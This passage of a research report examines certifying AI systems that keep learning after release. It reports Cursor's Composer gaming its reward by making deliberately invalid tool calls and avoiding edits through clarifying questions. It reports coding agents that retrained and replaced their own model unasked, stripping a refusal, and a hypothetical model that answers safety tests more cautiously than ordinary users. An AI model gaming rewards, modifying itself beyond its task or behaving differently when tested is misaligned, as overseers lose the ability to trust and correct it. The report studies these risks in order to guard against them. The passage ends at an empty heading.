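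Fixing the meanings makes the laboratory score more accurate, but it still needs true labels for the new classes and doesn't give group 14 a name.

### Asking people

Kaymak and colleagues built a system that asks someone what an object is called whenever it flags the object as unfamiliar. The system ignores answers that name one of the original categories, and it treats a new category as learned after 30 updates to that category's average vector.

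Final accuracy over old and new categories was 96.7% on CIFAR-10, 85.3% on CIFAR-100 and 81.7% on Tiny-ImageNet. Ordinary training on all the CIFAR-100 categories at once reached 89.7%, 4.4 points higher than learning one example at a time. Stopping at 30 updates instead of 50 reduced requests by about 26% and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

People can only label the objects that the system flags as unfamiliar. The researchers tuned the detector to have similar precision and recall, and its F-score, which combines the two, was between 76% and 81%. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the labeling requests were therefore unnecessary, and the system assigned a similar share of the unfamiliar objects to existing categories without flagging them.

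The answers are another source of error, which the experiment did not test. It used the datasets' own labels instead of asking people, so every answer was correct, immediate and consistently worded. On the road, one person might answer "cargo bike" and another "delivery trike", which would split one category into two. The driver also has no time to answer before the car must either brake or keep going.

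CONCLAD, the method of Rios and colleagues, asks far fewer questions. For each category it learns a compressed description of the members' feature vectors, then measures how much of a new vector the description fails to reproduce. Its novelty score is

*S* = (error under the best-fitting known category) / (error under the most likely new category)

A high score means the picture fits a new category much better than any known one. The system works in rounds, starting with a few labelled examples that reveal some of the new categories. After that, it uses its limited supply of labels on pictures close to the cut-off between old and new. In each round it also gives pseudo-labels to the highest-scoring 20% of apparently new pictures, then recomputes everything.

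With labels for 0.625% of the pictures, or about 62 in every 10,000, CONCLAD scored 99.3% on satellite images and 96.0% on a varied set of photographs. The score is the probability that a random picture from a new category gets a higher novelty score than a random picture from a known one, so guessing would give 50%. CONCLAD did worse on plants (73.6%) and CIFAR-100 (80.6%), even with twice the percentage of pictures labeled.

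The small budget works only because the system fills in most of the labels itself. Without pseudo-labels, the score on satellite images fell from 99.3% to 75.6%. With one round instead of several, it fell to 80.5%, which the researchers attribute to errors spreading from detection into learning. The score also measures only how well the system separates new categories from old ones, so a system could score well and still mix up two new categories. The researchers deliberately excluded changes in how old categories look, so these results don't show whether CONCLAD would recognise group 14 if it were bicycles in winter sun.

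### Asking a language model

A language model can name new categories faster than people can. Kaymak and colleagues considered using one that also processes images, but noted that it could not guarantee correct labels.

*GLEAN* (Zou, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on short texts such as questions to a bank. The method clusters the messages and sends the ten nearest the centre of each cluster to a language model, which returns a name and a one-line description for the cluster. The language model then chooses the best description for each of the 500 most ambiguous messages, and the encoder is trained to place each of these messages closer to its chosen description.

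With a quarter of the categories known in advance, clustering accuracy was 77.0% on the bank questions and 91.5% on a broader set of requests. The language model cost less than a dollar per run. When the researchers removed the descriptions and the choices based on them from a simpler version of the method, accuracy on the bank questions fell from 76.1% to 72.6%, so the names improved the grouping as well as helping readers understand it.

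The names were less dependable. They covered 77% of the true categories and scored 71% for similarity of meaning. In one failure, the language model received five messages from a single group and named the group "top_up_by_card". Two of the messages belonged to that category, but the other three belonged to a separate category for questions about which cards and currencies the bank supports. All five messages mention cards, so the name seems sensible, and a person reading only the name would have no reason to suspect a mixed group.

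The encoder also learns from the language model's choices, including wrong ones, so a bad description can lead it to put messages in the wrong group. On the 300 hardest bank questions, the language model picked the right category only 56% of the time, even after the researchers discarded its low-confidence answers.

Names for groups of pictures have a similar weakness. *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (2025) groups photographs by action, location or mood and names the groups automatically. The names were good where the encoder had relevant training. For colours, the method gave "turquoise" instead of "cyan". For moods, the names were often unrelated to the true ones, such as "admiring" for "relaxed". The encoder's training may well not cover a new kind of vehicle either.

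*Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (Reichard, Brasch and colleagues, 2025) applies automatic naming to road scenes. The system compares every part of an image with the names of the known classes and marks the regions that no name clearly matches best. It then compares candidate words with each marked region and adds the best fit to its vocabulary, without retraining. On 60 photographs of unusual road scenes, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 57.8%, compared with 45.0% for an earlier method. These figures measure how well the system located the objects and don't assess the words it chose.

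When set to find 95% of the unusual pixels, the system also marked 14.9% of the normal ones as unusual, against 9.2% for the best rival. Reichard and colleagues consider this less serious in their system, because the wrongly flagged pixels still get a meaningful name. But it is quite serious for a certified camera, because a pedestrian whom the system renames "mannequin" is no longer in a category that triggers approved braking.

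Liu and colleagues keep the model from inventing names by having it choose from a fixed list. But the list must already contain the names of the new classes, so somebody would have had to put "cargo cycle" on it before the first one appeared.

### Adding a category under human control

In research on open-world object detection, a person usually decides what the new classes are. *Looking Beyond the Known* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the detector gives every unfamiliar object the same placeholder label. A human expert reviews these objects and identifies the new classes, and the developer then updates the model with them.

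Shoeb and colleagues at the car supplier Continental and the Technical University of Berlin designed a version for driving. The system flags unknown objects, and a user decides which kinds are worth learning. The user describes the object in words or picks an example picture, and a search retrieves similar objects from the unlabelled footage. The developer then trains a small additional classifier, called a head, on the results. The original model stays frozen, partly because certification may restrict changes to it. A training penalty keeps the new head's categories away from the old ones.

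The experiment began with a model that recognised 19 classes of street object and added 16 more, including boxes, dogs and shopping trolleys. The overlap between predicted and true regions averaged 77.8% for the new classes and 80.3% for the original ones. Results for individual classes ranged from 95.3% for rubbish bins to 54.6% for crutches, so a manufacturer would have to approve the additions one by one. Each new head adds about 4% to the size of the model.

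In this procedure, a person decides that the car should know about cargo cycles and then looks for pictures of them, so there is never a group 14 to interpret. The main new source of error is the search. Its best match was correct between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on the footage and the type of query, so many of the training pictures could show the wrong thing unless someone checks them. The test pictures also came from the search results, so the scores are little evidence of how well the model recognizes objects the search missed. Adding a new head, like adding a prototype, could still move some bicycles out of their old category, but the paper does not measure how often this happened.

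### When a new group may affect braking

Supporters of autonomous discovery object that procedures like this are slow and expensive. Kaymak and colleagues argue that a system in an open world has to learn while it works, without engineers retraining it, although their own method still relies on people for labels. Rios and colleagues call full labelling costly and impractical. Reichard and colleagues' system can use a new word in the same image that prompted it. If cargo cycles become common in a city in spring and the next software version arrives in autumn, a car that relies on engineers for new categories will lack this one all summer.

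*VOLA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a category is of no use to a car's planner, the software that chooses its path, until someone has defined a response to it. The planner works with penalties, such as how bad it would be to hit something. Developers have already set these for cars and pedestrians, but not for new kinds of object. A deer and a fallen mattress may both be "unknown", yet they call for different manoeuvres, and even a correct name doesn't help if the planner has no entry for it.

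VOLA therefore predicts the consequences instead of naming the object. It ranks each part of the image on a seven-step scale for how suitable it is to drive on and a five-step scale for how severe a collision would be, with unprotected people and animals at the top. The researchers trained it in a simulator and tested it on real photographs of unexpected objects. It gave the correct severity rank 69.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the best system without a language model. An error rate of about three in ten is still too high for VOLA to decide on its own which objects the car may treat less cautiously.

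Engineers can avoid much of the delay without letting unnamed groups affect how the car drives. The car can collect and group pictures of cargo cycles from the first day, which speeds up the engineers' work whether or not the braking software uses the group. In the meantime, the car can keep a larger safety margin, which Shoeb and colleagues describe as the standard treatment of unknown objects. It will then be overcautious around every cargo cycle until someone has named the group and tested a response.

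This works only for objects that the car flags. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026), a small model in the car flags unfamiliar objects and a larger one in the cloud identifies them. The small model could not reliably label a rubbish bin or a vending machine, which did little harm because the larger model could. But the small model detected only 71% of the unknown objects in the validation test. The car gives no extra margin to an object that the small model misses or mistakes for something familiar, however carefully people name the groups.

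## Language models and agents that change in use

Language models raise the same certification problem as the road camera, on a much larger scale. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that also acts, for instance by editing files or sending email. Neither keeps a list of categories, so an engineer will never see a new one appear, like group 14. But tests before release cover only the version tested, and some of these systems change afterwards.

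### Fixed weights and stored memory

The best-known language models keep the same weights from one release to the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Developers train models on that kind of feedback in large blocks before release. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, June 2026) described the current generation of models as largely static because of catastrophic forgetting.

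Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. But in November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) still described language models as "trained once, frozen and deployed" in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*.

The stored memory does change in many of these products. Anthropic's Claude, for example, saves information from a user's chats in a separate database and consults it in later chats. This database is the external store described at the start of the report. As its contents change, the same question can get a different answer a month later, even though the weights stay the same.

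Many chatbots also search the web, so their answers change when web pages do. This is input drift, because the change comes from outside the system. A saved memory is closer to model drift, because the system wrote it.

Business customers can also train a model themselves. A common technique is low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a fixed base model. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adjust Gemini models this way. The customer chooses the data and when to train, so the result is a new version that someone can test before it is used.

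Researchers are also working on models that would store new information in their weights without a person having to start the process. Google's Titans design keeps the main model fixed and adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when an input is surprising. HOPE, a later Google model, has fast layers that update immediately and slow layers that stay stable. Its largest version had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the approach probably just makes a model forget a little less.

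*Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes a design that would make changes harder to detect. A second, smaller network would read what the user supplies, generate an adjustment to the main network's weights, and revise that adjustment during the session. The stored files would stay the same size, but the weights that produce the answers would be different for each session. A certifier who checked only that the main network's file matched the approved one would find nothing wrong.

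Fan and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights, graded answers and the means to run itself. The model diagnosed some of its own errors and edited the weights behind them, without training. One edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct answers. Over the first eight sessions in which each edit replaced the last, accuracy only rose, and the model submitted an edit only if its own tests supported it. The procedure needs an open model and a few hours on one graphics card, so a certifier cannot assume that only a large laboratory could produce a changed version.

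### Composer, a model that retrains on live use

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, is the fullest public account of a commercial language model learning from its users. It describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrained Composer, a model that works in the editor as an agent, reading files, running commands and changing code. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026.

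RL stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making outputs that earn a high reward more likely and outputs that earn a low one less likely. Developers usually do this before release, in simulated coding environments. A simulated computer can be very close to a real one, but a simulated user is much less convincing. Cursor therefore used real sessions, in a cycle with five steps:

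1. The editor records how people respond to the current version of Composer, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Cursor's software turns those responses into rewards.
3. A training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant losses.
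5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

The whole cycle took about five hours. At that pace, Cursor could release almost five versions a day, or about 1,750 a year. Cursor kept the cycle short because training works best when the data come from the version being updated. With data from an older version, training is more likely to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large amount of data.

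Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

All three measures improved with real users, which is better evidence than a laboratory score. But Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the gains are. The two measures of user response also resemble the signals Cursor trained on. A user may keep an edit that contains a security flaw because neither the user nor the model noticed the flaw.

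Composer learns from rewards, which come from people and can therefore contradict the model, whereas a discovery model learns from its own guesses. Composer does not group unfamiliar inputs or create new categories, and nothing in the published account suggests that it could.

Cursor's own tests before each release could still miss a gradual decline if they only check that a new version isn't significantly worse than the previous one. A loss of 0.1 points per release might be too small to notice, but over 100 releases, which Cursor could make in three weeks, the losses would add up to 10 points.

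SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product had become Grok Build by the end of November. The March account may therefore not describe how the current product learns.

### Two ways Composer learned to avoid penalties

Reinforcement learning improves whatever the reward measures, which may differ from what the developer wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a higher reward without doing the task better. Cursor found two examples in Composer.

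The first involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for discarded examples.

A simplified calculation shows why this works. Suppose an attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and Composer succeeds at a certain task 30% of the time. The average reward for trying is

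0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

Training therefore makes real attempts at that task less likely. Since the probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1, other outputs become more likely, including broken calls. A broken call never earns a reward, but its effective score of 0 is better than −0.4. On these numbers, a broken call has a higher effective score than a real attempt on any task with a success rate below 50%.

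Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. In the example, a broken call then also earns −1, so trying is better whenever there is any chance of success.

In the second example, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it had not written. It therefore learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Users sometimes want such questions, so the habit is hard to spot in a single conversation. However many questions Composer asked, the reward never began to favour editing again, so without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

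Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also harder to get away with. A simulated test records a higher score for a model that cheats, whereas real users want their work done and will complain. They add, correctly, that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. In both examples it did not, and Cursor discovered this only after the behaviour had changed.

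Users may also become less able to correct the model as its tasks get longer. In March, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expected future agents to work in the background for hours and receive feedback only once, on the finished result. That feedback would be clearer but less frequent, so a flaw in the model's behaviour could affect more work before anyone noticed it. Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer trained for particular organisations, which would mean there was no longer a single current version to test.

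### How further training can weaken refusals

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. This behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so later training can damage it, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. In the same way, learning about cargo cycles can damage a model's ability to recognise bicycles.

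A small model with two numbers makes this clear. Let *u* be its general tendency to do what a user asks, and let *v* be the amount it subtracts when a request looks harmful. The probability that it complies is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>)

where *s* = *u* for an ordinary request and *s* = *u* − *v* for a harmful one. Suppose that safety training leaves the model with *u* = 2 and *v* = 6. The developer then trains it further on ordinary requests alone and rewards it for being helpful, which raises *u* to 5.

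| | Complies with ordinary requests | Complies with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| After safety training | 88% | 1.8% |
| After further training | 99.3% | 27% |

The model now agrees to more than a quarter of harmful requests, although the further training included no harmful requests and left *v* unchanged. A test of ordinary requests would show only an improvement. To restore the original 1.8%, the developer would have to raise *v* to 9, for example by mixing harmful requests and correct refusals into the new training data, which is the replay method from the section on forgetting.

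A real model has billions of weights, and experiments would have to measure how much its refusals share with its other abilities. The example shows only that a model's refusals can weaken without anyone attacking it.

Live rewards could add to the pressure. Someone who is refused malicious code may well send an annoyed reply, which a system like Cursor's could count as dissatisfaction. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss refusals, so this is a risk in the general design, not a reported fault in Composer.

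Goemans and colleagues warn that a previously safe model could become unsafe through such accidental unlearning, or because malicious users feed it bad data. Their argument is about future systems, and they did not test it experimentally. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from September 2026, provides some experimental support. It describes controlled tests in which coding agents retrained and replaced the model they ran on during routine maintenance, without any instruction to do so. In the tests, such retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned.

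Restricting updates to protect a model's earlier behaviour does not always prevent forgetting. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) tests this kind of defence on ordinary answers instead of refusals. The experiments trained language models on new material while restricting each update so that, by a mathematical measure, it barely affected what they had learned before. All 8,192 updates in the main study met the restriction. Under these conditions, the share of earlier answers that a model from the Mistral family could give fell from 100% to about 4%.

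One possible reason is the higher-order damage described in the section on forgetting. Retention also depends on when the restriction is applied. Standard training programs use an optimiser, which rescales the gradient before changing the weights. In a second experiment, retention was about 58 points lower when the restriction was applied after this rescaling than when it was applied before.

The same experiments raise a problem for any model that its developer releases every few hours. With one form of protection, the model had only 29.9% of its earlier answers intact after 16 updates and 37.0% after 64, but 97.8% at the end. Testing only the final version would miss the earlier losses, while users of a continuously released model would have been working with the bad versions.

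Replay also reached 97.8%, but on a separate, stricter test the model trained with replay retained 74.0% and the other model 54.6%. Two updated models can therefore get the same score on a developer's usual test and differ by almost 20 points on another. If the same is true of refusals, a short list of harmful requests would be a weak check on whether an update had preserved safety training.

At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi argued that a model that keeps learning after release breaks a rule taught to machine learning students, which is never to mix training with testing. Transformer reports that Choi concluded earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

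### Different changes need different updates

A developer who wants a language model to learn in use has to choose a method. *Continual Learning in Transition* (August 2026), a survey, lists methods for every stage of a model's life, from early training to use after release. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight methods and finds that none is best for every kind of change.

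The comparison treats every method as a rule for getting from one state of the system to the next:

θ<sub>*k*</sub> = *U*(θ<sub>*k*−1</sub>, *D*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Here *D*<sub>*k*</sub> is the new data at stage *k*, *U* is the update, and θ<sub>*k*</sub> is the system after the update. The update may change the weights or rewrite the instructions the model is given before each task. After every stage, the researchers tested the system on all the stages.

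The eight methods fall into four pairs:

- **Rewriting instructions.** GEPA and ACE leave the weights alone. GEPA revises the model's standing instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a list of written advice.
- **Learning from examples.** SFT trains the model on correct answers. SDFT does too, but also pulls the model towards its own previous version.
- **Learning from scored attempts.** GRPO has the model answer each question several times and favours the answers that score above the others. SDPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers.
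- **Compressing information.** Cartridges stores a compressed summary beside a fixed model. In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

The main tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about 8 billion weights. The last test also used a larger model from the same family.

| What changes | Test | Stronger results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Using software tools, then finance, then biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting score in all three | GEPA gained almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it |
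| Individual facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | GRPO improved on changed facts without a matching loss on unchanged ones | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| A slow trend | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62% | GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse on later years |
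| The agent's own effects | Chains of tasks in an email program | ACE and SFT both beat models without learning | Success fell as the chains grew longer |

SDFT did best when the subject changed and worst when facts changed, apparently because it keeps the model close to its previous version. This protects old skills while the model learns a new subject such as biology, but it also makes it harder to replace an old answer when a fact changes. The paper calls this failure "catastrophic memorizing", the counterpart of catastrophic forgetting.

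GRPO had the opposite pattern. It depends on the reward to pick out the better answers, which works when a fact is either right or wrong. But a share price can rise for reasons unrelated to the company's report, so the reward often favoured a badly reasoned answer that happened to be right.

The GEPA results matter most for products that keep their weights fixed. GEPA achieved the highest scores on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last stage, but over the same period its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The procedure tested each new set of instructions only on facts that had changed, so it could not detect this loss. A developer who updates only a chatbot's written instructions, or lets the chatbot update them, can therefore cause forgetting.

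The email tests come closest to how people use agents. In one chain, the agent had to create a label, rename it and attach the renamed label to a particular message, so each step depended on the one before. On three-step chains, written advice from ACE raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model failed every chain longer than one step until the researchers trained it on successful examples from a stronger agent. It then completed 40% of three-step chains but only 6.7% of ten-step ones.

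Some of these differences are small. Each stage of the Wikipedia test had only 50 questions on changed facts, so GRPO's best gain, 6.2 points, is about three questions. According to the paper's appendix, many of the Wikipedia changes were only reformatting, which made the conflict between learning new facts and keeping old ones look larger than it was. The paper also says that larger models may behave differently and that its results are not a definitive ranking.

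The methods were also sensitive to settings hidden from users. Each stage of weight training had only about 16 steps, and when the researchers made SFT's steps ten times larger, the model collapsed within roughly one stage. So they had to tune the step size separately for each method and type of data. A developer can do this in a laboratory, but not for data that have yet to arrive. A deployed model may receive data on a new subject, a changed fact and a slow trend in the same week, and an update method that passed its tests on one of these could fail on another.

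## Why a certificate can stop describing the model

Suppose the road camera classified every object correctly in its approval tests, and the manufacturer received a certificate. A year later, a regulator can use those results to judge the camera only if they still apply to it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, treats assurance as an argument from evidence. That argument supports confidence in a system only "while operating within its defined scope". For the camera, the argument rests on three premises.

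| Premise | Frozen model | Model that learns categories |
|---|---|---|
| The car still runs the model that the engineers tested | Holds | Fails when the model moves a prototype, adds one or adjusts its encoder |
| The camera meets the same kinds of input as in the tests | Can fail, for instance when cargo cycles become common | Can fail, and the new inputs also change the model |
| The list of categories is the same, and each name has the same meaning | Holds unless people redefine a name | Fails when the model opens a category or one category absorbs part of another |

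Kapusta and colleagues conclude that a declaration of assurance must depend on continuing work to maintain it.

### What a clean test proves

If a model's true error rate is *p*, it passes *n* independent tests without an error with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A model with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without an error. A model with a higher error rate has an even smaller chance, so engineers call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate after 3,000 clean tests. When there are no errors, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. A single error in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000 clean tests.

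The tests must be independent and a random sample of what the camera will record. Three thousand frames from one drive do not qualify, because neighbouring frames show the same objects. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the authority fix the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs before any testing starts. The engineers can then calculate how many tests they need.

If the mix of inputs changes but the model does not, the old result can still give a weaker bound on the error rate. If no kind of scene becomes more than *w* times as common as it was in the tests, no kind of error does either, so the error rate is at most *w* times the old one. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) applies the same reasoning to changes between model versions. If night scenes become three times as common and no other kind of scene grows by more, the camera's bound rises from 0.1%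 to 0.3%. But if the tests contained no cargo cycles, no value of *w* is large enough, and 3,000 error-free tests give no bound for a street full of them.

### How far a changed model can be from its test results

When the model changes, engineers can compare it with a saved copy of the certified version. Call the certified version *f*<sub>0</sub> and the current one *f*<sub>1</sub>, and keep the inputs and the correct labels fixed. The proof takes two lines:

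1. Whenever *f*<sub>1</sub> is wrong, either *f*<sub>0</sub> is wrong too, or *f*<sub>0</sub> is right and the two versions disagree.
2. Therefore P(*f*<sub>1</sub> wrong) ≤ P(*f*<sub>0</sub> wrong) + P(*f*<sub>0</sub> ≠ *f*<sub>1</sub>).

If the certified version has an error rate of at most 0.1% and the current version disagrees with it on 2% of inputs, the current version's error rate is at most 2.1%.

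Engineers can measure disagreement without labels by running both versions on the same footage. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) traces the idea to papers from 2004 and 2005 and gives a version for errors that aren't equally serious. If no answer can have a loss greater than *B*, the average loss changes by at most *B* times the disagreement rate. The loss must depend only on the model's answer and the true label, so this bound doesn't cover a requirement on the model's stated confidence.

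The disagreement rate also sets a minimum for the current version's error rate. When two versions give different answers, at least one is wrong. The versions disagree on 2% of inputs and the certified version is wrong on at most 0.1%, so the current version must be wrong on at least 1.9%. Few of the changed answers can be improvements, because the certified version had almost no errors to correct. For a less accurate model, the same 2% could be all improvements or all new errors.

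The disagreement rate is an estimate. If the versions differ on 40 of 2,000 inputs, the measured rate is 2%, but its 95% upper bound is about 2.6%. The engineer is relying on two 95% statements, and the guaranteed confidence that both are true is only 90%. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result is worse. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, an auditor who recalculated an ordinary 95% bound after every five inputs wrongly certified 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit. Statistical methods designed for continuous checking avoid this but need more data.

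As with Cursor's frequent releases, small changes add up if engineers compare each version only with the one before it. After 50 updates of 2% each, the bound on the total change reaches 100% and is useless. The manufacturer should therefore keep the certified version and compare every later version directly with it.

### Pedestrians and other rare cases

The bound covers the average error over all inputs, and the most serious failures may be a tiny part of that average. If pedestrians make up 0.5% of the camera's inputs, an update that makes the model miss every pedestrian, and changes nothing else, causes 0.5% disagreement with the original model. The bound on the overall error rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.6%.

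The original test has the same weakness. A random sample of 3,000 inputs would contain about 15 pedestrians. Even if the model classified all 15 correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for pedestrians would be 18%. A certifier who cares about pedestrians needs a separate test with thousands of them.

Balachandran's costs show the problem. If missing a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as confusing a car with a bicycle, *B* is 1,000 on a scale where the confusion costs 1. Two per cent disagreement then allows the average cost per input to rise by as much as 20, which is too high a limit to be useful.

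An engineer without labels can partly check whether the current version still recognizes pedestrians by counting how often it disagrees when the certified version classified an input as a pedestrian. This will show if the current version has started mistaking pedestrians for something else, but it won't find pedestrians that the certified version also missed.

### When the list of categories grows

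The two-line proof assumed that the correct answers stay the same. Suppose the original tests counted "unknown" as the right answer for a cargo cycle, and the manufacturer later adds "cargo cycle" to the list. The right answer has now changed for every cargo cycle, so the bound needs a third term:

P(*f*<sub>1</sub> wrong, new labels) ≤ P(*f*<sub>0</sub> wrong, old labels) + P(*f*<sub>0</sub> ≠ *f*<sub>1</sub>) + P(old label ≠ new label)

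Suppose cargo cycles make up 3% of inputs and the update works perfectly: the camera identifies every cargo cycle and otherwise answers as before. Its true error rate is still at most 0.1%. But the two versions disagree on 3% of inputs, and the correct labels have changed for 3%, so the bound is 0.1% + 3% + 3% = 6.1%.

Comparing actions instead of names avoids this penalty, because the list of actions does not grow when the list of categories does. If the certificate concerns braking, the engineer can reduce both versions' answers to "brake" or "do not brake" and measure how often they disagree. Somebody still has to decide the right action for each new category, and nobody has done so for an unnamed one such as group 14.

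### The argument that evaluations expire

The AI researcher Fazl Barez makes a broader argument in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. When a government safety institute tests a model and writes a report, the process works because people then use the model that was tested. If the model keeps learning from its users, the report gradually stops describing the model they are using.

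Barez illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that adjusts its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its safety tests and goes into use. The essay then describes three ways it could change over six months, all of them hypothetical:

- Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons. It becomes better at exploiting such flaws, so the original test underestimates what it can do.
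- Some users object when CodeBot refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have a good reason. CodeBot learns that an objection usually means the request is fine, and it refuses less often.
- CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of safety tests. It answers those more cautiously than it answers ordinary users.

Of the three, the weakening of refusals has the most experimental support, which comes from Irregular's tests of agents that retrained the model they ran on. Barez gives no measured example of a deployed model that learned to recognise tests this way.

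Barez also worries that constant testing would become training data, so that the model would learn to pass tests. Testing a copy avoids this, but does not help if the model has already learned from its users what a test looks like.

The essay also treats the evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next version, which overlooks input drift.

Barez conceded that large-scale continual learning had not reached the leading models and was probably still some way off. Two months later, Cursor described its five-hour cycle for Composer. Composer differs from CodeBot because each version was fixed and tested before release. But if an outside institute had needed two weeks to evaluate one version, about 67 newer ones would have been released by the time it finished.

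Some authors think of the evidence behind a certificate as ageing. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) models the loss of confidence as a smooth exponential decay. In its examples, which are illustrative rather than measured, a stable classifier in unchanging surroundings might keep its approval for years, while an agent in a shifting market might need a new one within weeks. The paper concedes that real evidence often loses its value suddenly. To allow for both gradual and sudden loss, *R-BED* (2026) proposes that reviewers look at the evidence again when a set period ends or when something the evidence depends on changes, whichever comes first.

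Whether a certificate still describes a model that learns depends more on the number and size of the model's updates than on the certificate's age. The drifting prototype in the earlier example stopped matching a bicycle after sixteen updates, however long those took. Even a single change can make a certificate out of date. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an agent that tests hypotheses on data, with a target of at most 10% false positives. Replacing its language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised the estimated false positive rate from 8.2% to 78.0% on one benchmark.

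### When a certificate survives a change

A changed model does not always need a new certificate. In the simplest case, the change is so small that the disagreement bound stays within the permitted error rate. Balachandran tested routine updates to classifiers, such as storing the weights with less precision or retraining with a different random seed. The typical disagreement ranged from almost zero to about 0.3%, and unlabelled data alone were enough to approve 56% of these harmless updates. However, another way of shrinking the final layer, halving the rank of its weight matrix, sounds equally routine but reduced accuracy by a median of 14 points.

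Even a 0.3% change would quadruple the road camera's bound, from 0.1% to 0.4%. Language models can change by more than that without any update. Usama and Qadir ran each model twice and changed only which questions the computer processed together, which slightly alters the rounding. A Qwen model changed its answers to 0.71% of multiple-choice questions, and a Llama model to 0.95%.

#### Changes that stay in a harmless part

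A manufacturer might argue that an update affects only what the certificate does not cover. Usama and Qadir tested this idea on language models. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is meant to affect. A changed answer to any other input counts as leakage.

In one experiment, training the Qwen model on 2,000 medical questions changed its answers to 22.1% of the medical questions in the test and 9.9% of the others. Because most of the test questions were not medical, only a third of the changed answers were in medicine, the declared area. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have found nothing wrong, even though 7.7% of the non-medical answers had switched between right and wrong.

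Another update was supposed to teach a model to file science and technology news under business. In the training questions, science and technology was always option D and business was always option C. The model learned to prefer the letter C, and when it changed an answer on another subject, the new answer was C more than 80% of the time. Across the medical, legal and news updates, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were in the declared area.

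An extra training term that keeps the model's other answers close to its old ones reduced the leakage enough to certify a limit of 5%. That limit may be acceptable for a general assistant, but it is 50 times the camera's permitted error rate. No version qualified for open-ended chat.

The camera's manufacturer could enforce the separation through the design rather than rely on training to preserve it. The approved classifier would examine every object first and pass only those it flags as unknown to the learning part. The learning part could then add any number of categories without changing any answer of "car", "pedestrian" or "bicycle". It could still put a flagged pedestrian in the wrong new category, so the car must still drive cautiously around every flagged object.

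#### Limits that hold whatever the model learns

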